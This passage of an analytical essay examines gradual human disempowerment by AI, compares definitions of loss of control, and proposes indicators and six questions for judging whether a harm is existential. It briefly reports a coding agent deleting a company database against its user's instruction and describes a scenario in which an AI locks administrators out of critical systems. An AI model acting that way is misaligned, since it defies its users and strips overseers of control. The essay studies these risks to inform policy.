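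The analogy depends on the monkeys losing their share of the city's wealth. Greenblatt, like Davidson, expects people to own the capital and have AI systems invest it well, so people need not fall behind. Duvenaud says he is unsure who is right, and that it depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, for instance, or they might try to outdo one another with threats and binding commitments that make a settlement impossible.

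A commenter in the same discussion shared Greenblatt's and Roger's doubts, but for a reason neither of them relies on. The commenter argued that humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire killed almost everyone else and lived on with obedient AI systems. On an expected-value definition, however, such a world could easily be an existential catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment could matter even if it always left somebody in control. The co-author who discussed Roger's conditions is interested in it partly because it could make an AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. Gradual disempowerment would then be an existential risk factor.

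### If one society keeps its influence

A society that kept control of its institutions could help others regain control of theirs. When East Germany's government lost control in 1989, its citizens had a richer and freer German state next door. The following March they voted for parties that wanted rapid unification, and by October their country had joined West Germany. An independent society could also shelter exiles, preserve skills that others had lost, or use force.

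A loss of influence in one country, or even in most of the world, is therefore much weaker evidence of permanence than a loss everywhere. But a society where people still have influence has to survive, and competition may make that difficult. One participant in the discussion with Greenblatt proposed a simple model in which two groups of people each ask their AI systems to make the group as powerful as possible, and the more powerful group survives. One group adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. The participant predicts that the other group will win, and that none of its human members will still be in power.

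Greenblatt replied that the condition need not put the careful group at much of a disadvantage if alignment is solved. Its AI systems could pursue power just as effectively and still let people decide how the resources are eventually used. If alignment isn't solved, the group has to spend time on it. He imagines two AI companies in a race that only one can win, with the careful company anywhere from three months ahead to three months behind. If it spends an extra month on alignment, its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. If that month also has only an even chance of solving the problem, people keep control in one case in six.

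The participants disagree about whether human control would reduce economic output once or keep slowing its growth. Consider two countries with economies of equal size. If keeping people in charge causes the first country a single loss of 10 per cent, its economy stays at 90 per cent of the size of its rival's. If it instead lowers the first country's annual growth rate by 2 percentage points, that country's economy is only 37 per cent as large as its rival's after 50 years, and 14 per cent as large after a century.

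A smaller country can survive if its enemies would suffer too much from attacking it, as North Korea has beside a far richer neighbour. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests an extreme fallback for people who can't stop a fierce contest between AI-run economies or armies. They could wait in a bunker, or as computer copies of their own brains, and afterwards take control of whatever their AI delegates had won. This would work only if the delegates stayed loyal and nobody else's AI systems found the bunker.

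Competition also makes it harder to lock in any particular regime. The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe needs a coalition too strong for outsiders to defeat, whereas gradual disempowerment depends on rivals pushing one another to hand more decisions to AI. As long as those rivals are evenly matched, any of them might fall. Humans might still not regain influence if one AI-run state replaced another, just as peasants often gained nothing from a change of king.

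An agreement to end the competition could remove the pressure on countries that wanted to keep people in charge. But if it created a single authority with overwhelming force, it would also remove outside rivals, which have brought down many regimes. Countries would be safer if the agreement left several of them able to withdraw and govern themselves.

### The point of no return

People could lose the ability to change course long before they lost their influence. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives three examples. In the first, a developer is about to release a superhuman AI system that nobody knows how to align, and others are so close behind that stopping that developer would achieve little. The other two are more gradual. Narrow AI systems could spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, while companies and politicians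 block any change of direction. Or persuasive technology could divide society into hostile camps that no longer take warnings about AI seriously.

Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He thinks that day might come years before obvious milestones, such as the world economy doubling in four years. For gradual disempowerment, the relevant people would include voters, officials and anyone else who could still change the outcome.

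A society could lose the ability to restore human control before most people notice serious harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a society's capacity for reform starts at 100 points and falls by 5 a year as it loses skills and independent institutions. Restoring human control takes 20 points at first, but the requirement rises by 5 a year as dependence on AI grows. After year 8, the requirement exceeds the society's capacity. If most people notice serious harm only in year 15, they are seven years too late. If reform takes three years to carry out, it would have to begin by year 5.

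A critic of Kokotajlo's post objected that influence declines continuously, so any single date is only approximate. Kokotajlo himself notes that influence might not all disappear on one day. An approximate date is still useful to someone deciding when to act, because an effort that begins after it is likely to fail. But nobody has measured either quantity in the example for a real society, so a claim that the date is near or already past needs more support than a general sense that people are losing control.

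### Can the response wait?

Davidson, by contrast, suggests leaving work on gradual disempowerment until later, because it would unfold slowly and in view. He argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup becomes obvious, it may be too late, and powerful opponents will be resisting any attempt to stop it. With gradual disempowerment, people could study the problem as it happened and, with help from AI systems far more capable than current ones, respond much more effectively than they could today. If everyone was about to lose all influence, everyone would also have a very strong reason to prevent it.

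In the invented example, this would mean that AI increases the society's capacity for reform. If capacity rose by 5 points a year instead of falling, it would always exceed the requirement, and there would be no point of no return. If AI only slowed the decline to 1 point a year, the society would still lose the ability to act after about 13 years, before most people had noticed the harm. Waiting is safe only if AI strengthens people's ability to respond at least as fast as their dependence on it grows.

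Better advice may not add much to that ability if people don't want to hear it. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's former president, could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls. They would have warned him against the policy, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. The commenter saw no reason to think access to an AI system would have changed the result. Religious believers might also avoid an AI system known for changing people's beliefs, and developers might retrain one that stated an unpopular truth.

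Another participant joked about a user who does ask. The AI system confirms that society is losing control and that only a sweeping reform of government would help. It then says that it can't give advice on destabilizing the government, because that would be illegal, and offers some mental health tips instead. Developers have good reasons to stop AI systems from helping with rebellions, but the same rule could protect a government that had made lawful reform impossible.

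Davidson's side also has a good argument that early work might achieve little. A commenter on a review of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined a small group in 1990 who foresaw the fake news and weakening democracies of 2020. Even with $100 million a year, the group might not have done much, since far more people failed to solve those problems once they could see them. Duvenaud answered that research on AI systems that might turn against people still needs more money, and that gradual disempowerment has far fewer projects ready to fund.

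The case for waiting is strongest when the right policy depends on how AI develops. For example, nobody can design a good tax on AI profits for 2050 without knowing who will earn them. The case for waiting is much weaker for measures that need the bargaining power people have now, because they may have lost that power by the time the need is obvious.

Greenblatt proposes one such measure, a law requiring AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models so that those companies can adapt the models for different users. People could then choose AI advisers that the original developer didn't control, and governments would not have to make the most powerful models freely available to everyone. Developers would probably resist losing some control over their products, so legislators would have a better chance of passing the law while developers still needed workers, customers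 and the government's permission to build.

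## How to judge whether a harm is becoming existential

Governments can protect people's bargaining power in time only if they can tell which harms might lead to a permanent loss. Researchers and official bodies have proposed several criteria, mostly for "loss of control", which means roughly that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The proposals differ on whether loss of control must also be irreversible, which is crucial in deciding whether a harm is existential.

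### Severity and persistence

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research (2025), compares loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set off. Interrupting the harm doesn't include repairing the damage already done, so persistence doesn't measure whether people can recover.

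The playbook distinguishes three degrees:

- Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain. For example, a coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
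- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict, all four of them extinction. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, a threshold for national-level events from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The researchers converted each cost into a score:

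score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, the cheapest of the 12 scenarios ($30 billion) scores 71, and extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100.

Because few scenarios had enough detail to estimate persistence separately, the researchers used the same cost for both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and a permanent loss appears at the same point as a temporary one that costs as much. Suppose the world economy produces $110 trillion a year, roughly its recent size, and a depression keeps output 10 per cent lower for 50 years. The total loss is $550 trillion, the same as for extinction, although the world recovers from the depression. Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be the best proxy and suggest that later work could use health or well-being instead.

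Cost is even less useful for judging gradual disempowerment, because a world whose people had lost all influence might be richer than ours. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study as too uncertain, and they describe their highest degree mainly as extinction. Their scale can rank the disasters that might precede a collapse, but a government that relied on it could completely miss a loss of human influence.

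### A state of vulnerability

The playbook's idea of a "state of vulnerability" applies better to slow harms. A society is in this state once AI systems have, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People could create this state by giving AI systems more authority over critical services, or the systems could create it by exploiting security flaws. A society could remain in it for years without suffering any damage, much like the weakened society in the accumulative hypothesis.

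Stix and colleagues argue that a vulnerable society would very probably lose control eventually, because every deployment is another chance for it to happen. This holds if the risk stays constant: with an illustrative 0.5 per cent chance each year, the chance over a century is 39 per cent. But if better safeguards reduced the yearly chance by a twentieth each year, the total would stay below 10 per cent however long the society lasted. The argument therefore depends on how quickly safeguards improve, and their playbook does not estimate any probabilities.

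The researchers also think a loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, either misalignment or an ordinary software failure. But gradual disempowerment can happen without any particular system malfunctioning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more broadly that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, which fits gradual disempowerment better.

### Can people regain control?

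The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A loss lasting only a few hours could meet this definition. The code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as one of six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, but does not require it. Irreversibility does affect how quickly developers must report an incident. They have two days if a model leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days if it leads to a death.

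The International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition. Its 2025 edition required that people have "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left unclear whether a very difficult recovery would count. The 2026 edition, as quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), settles the question by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording but explicitly includes cases in which people give up control passively.

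| Definition | What people have lost | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Control of one or more AI systems | Yes: no clear path |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Control of one or more AI systems | Yes: extremely costly or impossible |
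| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Control of advanced AI systems, including control that people gave up | Yes: no clear path |
| Strict loss of control, from Stix and colleagues | The ability to stop a harm as severe as extinction | Yes: impossible |

A literal reading of the European code would already count the coding agent's deletion of a database as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant this, because a systemic risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market. The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude the case because the user regained control easily. But even this stricter definition covers many events that are not existential, since people can recover from extreme harm.

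Gruetzemacher distinguishes between losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse and those that would be impossible to reverse. In the first case, governments need plans for containing the AI system and repairing the damage. In the second, they can only prepare in advance. Gruetzemacher adds that people might survive an irreversible loss of control, but in a dystopia or without any influence.

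Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as an accident and lists it as extremely hard, rather than impossible, to reverse. The suggested response to accidents is a circuit breaker, an automatic halt like those that pause stock trading during a crash. This suits AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow, but it fits gradual disempowerment poorly because a slow decline may never produce an event sharp enough to trigger the halt. Halting an AI system that has replaced its human staff also leaves nobody to do the work, whereas a stock exchange still has its traders when it reopens.

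Gruetzemacher also argues that good preparation can make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible. For example, people could keep physical switches for shutting down power supplies by hand. Whether a loss is permanent therefore depends partly on preparation, so an assessment can go out of date when someone adds or removes such a safeguard.

### Measuring lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking people's influence directly, with separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics.

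One measure is the share of GDP that AI earns, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. Governments publish labour's share, but national accounts normally treat an AI system's earnings as income of the company that owns it, so in 2026 statisticians would have to estimate AI's share. The result could be misleadingly low if AI work is cheap. Suppose AI performs 1,000 tasks at 10 cents each, and people perform 10 tasks at $100 each. AI does 99 per cent of the tasks but earns only 9 per cent of the income. The figure could also be alarmingly high in an economy where human owners still firmly direct their AI systems.

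Another indicator is the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. Company accounts don't usually record this, though some AI developers publish related figures. Anthropic, for example, reports how often people are involved in its business customers' agent actions, but most of those actions are far from major decisions. Anyone surveying companies would also have to define "mainly", because a board that approves every recommendation from its AI system still appears on paper to be making the decisions. A rule that penalized companies for AI decisions would encourage more such approvals, and the indicator would improve while people's influence stayed the same.

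For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of widely consumed content that people make. Researchers can estimate this from samples, but they have to find out how each work was made, and many combine human and AI writing. They also have to weight each work by its audience. If AI made 90 per cent of new songs but listeners spent 95 per cent of their time on music by people, a count of new songs would greatly exaggerate AI's influence. A count of human authors would also miss AI's influence on authors who got all their opinions from a chatbot.

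The political indicators include the complexity of legislation and how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Researchers can measure complexity from published laws, but laws were hard to read long before AI, and a chatbot may help citizens understand them. A more useful indicator is whether a vote or court ruling changes what a government does, and how long that takes. In the Robodebt case, the government kept using its method for years after a tribunal first rejected it.

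Nobody has established at what level any of these indicators should cause alarm. Kasirzadeh says that setting a critical threshold would require risk assessments, historical precedents, a range of expert opinion and regular updates, and leaves that to other work. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds as an open research question.

A worsening trend can't replace a threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them:

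G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t)

They warn that the gap could widen while safeguards are still adequate, or stay the same size when it is already unsafe. The two quantities also have no common unit, so for now the equation is only a way to think about the problem.

The economic and cultural indicators measure how much people have handed over to AI rather than whether they could take it back. Two banks might each let AI make 95 per cent of their lending decisions, but one might also run its lending without AI for a week every year. A regulator who compared only the percentages would miss this difference, which is the most important one. They could learn more by asking each bank to show how long it would need to put people back in charge of these decisions.

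### Six questions

Sienicki and Sienicki break the route to permanent disempowerment into separate transitions. AI takes over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose every realistic way of restoring it. Each transition needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not establish the next. The same approach works for collapse and extinction, and it leads to six questions about any harm:

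1. Which end state would it lead to: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment?
2. By what steps would it lead there, and what is the evidence for each?
3. How widely would it spread, and who would be left to help?
4. What means of correction would people still have?
5. Why would those means fail?
6. Why would the loss be permanent and not merely long?

The order of these questions is useful because later answers depend on earlier ones. Elections and courts are important for correcting disempowerment, but seeds and hand tools would be more useful to survivors of a collapse. Similarly, judging whether outside help would fail requires knowing how many countries the harm would reach.

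Someone who can answer only the first two questions has described a possible route but has not shown that society is likely to follow it to the end. If the last question has no good answer, the harm could still be a catastrophe or an existential risk factor.

### Changing one case step by step

In an imaginary country, an automated system pays benefits to 5 million people and wrongly penalizes another 400,000. Some of them lose their homes. The courts can order refunds, and experienced staff can reassess the claims. This harm is serious, but it has no plausible route to any of the three end states.

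The number of wrongly penalized people is the same in every row of the table. Each row adds one condition to those above it.

| Added condition | How people could still reverse it | What the harm has become |
|---|---|---|
| None | A court orders refunds, and staff reassess the claims | Serious but reversible |
| Nobody can process claims without the system | The agency trains new staff | Serious and slow to reverse |
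| Similar systems run the tax office, the police and the courts, and few people understand them | Voters elect a government that replaces the systems | A national failure of oversight |
| The government no longer needs its citizens' work or obedience, and ignores elections | Other countries apply pressure, or the rulers quarrel | Disempowerment in one country |
| The same happens in every country | Rulers give way or lose control of their systems | Worldwide disempowerment that may or may not last |
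| AI systems maintain the arrangement against everyone, including the rulers | They have no realistic way | Permanent disempowerment |

In the second row, if a judge orders the agency to switch the system off, the 5 million people it pays correctly will also lose their money until the agency has trained new staff. The judge may therefore leave the system running even though everyone knows it is faulty. Citizens can still solve the problem by spending time and money. They can do so in the third row too, but they would have to rebuild several institutions at once.

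The fourth row is a much larger step because people can no longer rely on legal means of correction. Dictatorships have often ignored elections, but they have always needed human officials and soldiers. The last two rows have no precedent. The final case is existential if the influence people have lost was most of what made their future valuable.

The last case is existential because people can no longer change the system. This would be true even if the system had by then corrected all 400,000 mistakes and were paying everybody generously. An inspector who counted only wrong decisions would report steady improvement while people were losing that ability. Correcting the errors would still help the victims, but it would reduce the existential risk only if it also preserved people's ability to make corrections.

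The five added conditions may also make one another more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an independent 30 per cent chance. The chance of all five is then about 0.24 per cent. If each condition instead makes the next more likely, so that the chances are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the chance of all five is 2.5 per cent, about ten times higher. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely each condition is once the earlier ones are in place.

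The same benefits system could also contribute to a collapse. People it had wrongly penalized might stop trusting officials and ignore their instructions during an epidemic. But to show that this could be existential, one would still have to identify a disaster that such distrust would make much worse, and explain why no survivors anywhere could rebuild. One faulty system would probably add very little to the risk.

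### Two opposite errors

One error is to call every serious harm existential. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over minor failures would make people sceptical of real dangers. Exaggerating a threat could also lead governments to take drastic measures. In Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response to a hostile AI system, governments shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome. If they misjudged the threat, they would cause a catastrophe needlessly. The label can also distract from ordinary remedies. For example, victims of a faulty benefits system should get refunds whether or not the system threatens humanity's future.

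The opposite error is to wait for proof that can only come too late. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may find it hard to identify the moment when they lost control. Proof that the loss is permanent is especially hard to get in time, since the most convincing evidence would be the failure of every serious attempt to regain influence.

The expected loss from waiting depends on how much less effective a late response would be. Suppose a harm has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 units. A safeguard uses up 1 unit and prevents 80 per cent of the loss if people adopt it now. The total expected loss from acting now is 2 units, 1 for the safeguard and 1 for the remaining risk.

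People who wait for proof pay for the safeguard only if the danger is real. Waiting has an expected cost of 1.05 units if the safeguard still prevents 80 per cent of the loss, and 3.05 units if it prevents only 40 per cent. Waiting is therefore better than acting now only if the late safeguard would prevent more than about 61 per cent of the loss. If people would respond more effectively later, as Davidson expects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, waiting is clearly the better choice here.

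The larger the possible loss, the less room there is for delay. If the possible loss is 10,000 units, waiting is worse than acting now even if the delay reduces the safeguard's effectiveness only from 80 to 79 per cent. But if the possible loss is a million units, the same reasoning makes the safeguard worth 80 times its cost even when the chance of that loss is only 1 in 10,000. Anyone who can persuade a government that a harm is existential can therefore win support for very expensive measures on very weak evidence.

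A government can limit both errors by asking for stronger evidence before more damaging measures. Requiring a benefits agency to keep some staff who can process claims by hand is cheap, easy to undo, and would help in an ordinary computer failure, so good answers to the first few questions are enough to justify it. Shutting down a national power grid would require convincing answers to all six.

### How likely is permanent disempowerment?

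In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a ratio and not a probability, and it is unclear whether he is comparing disempowerment with each of the other two outcomes or with both together. If, for illustration, the other two outcomes each had a 10 per cent chance and could not both happen, his guess would imply a 1 per cent chance of disempowerment on the first reading and 2 per cent on the second.

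Davidson's guess would combine gradual and sudden routes even if it were precise. He classifies outcomes by who ends up with power and whether AI is aligned, but power could become concentrated in a coup or over decades of economic change. If half of the 10 per cent chance of extreme concentration came from slow economic and political change, the chance that most people gradually lose their influence would rise by 5 percentage points, to 6 or 7 per cent, before counting his scenario of moderately misaligned AI. Someone could therefore accept Davidson's guess and still think that a gradual loss is quite likely.

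A survey of experts would need separate questions about how quickly people might lose influence, whether anyone would keep it, whether AI would be misaligned and whether the loss would be permanent. Asked only for the chance of an "AI catastrophe", two experts could both answer 10 per cent when one was thinking of a sudden takeover and the other of a slow transfer of power to a few companies.
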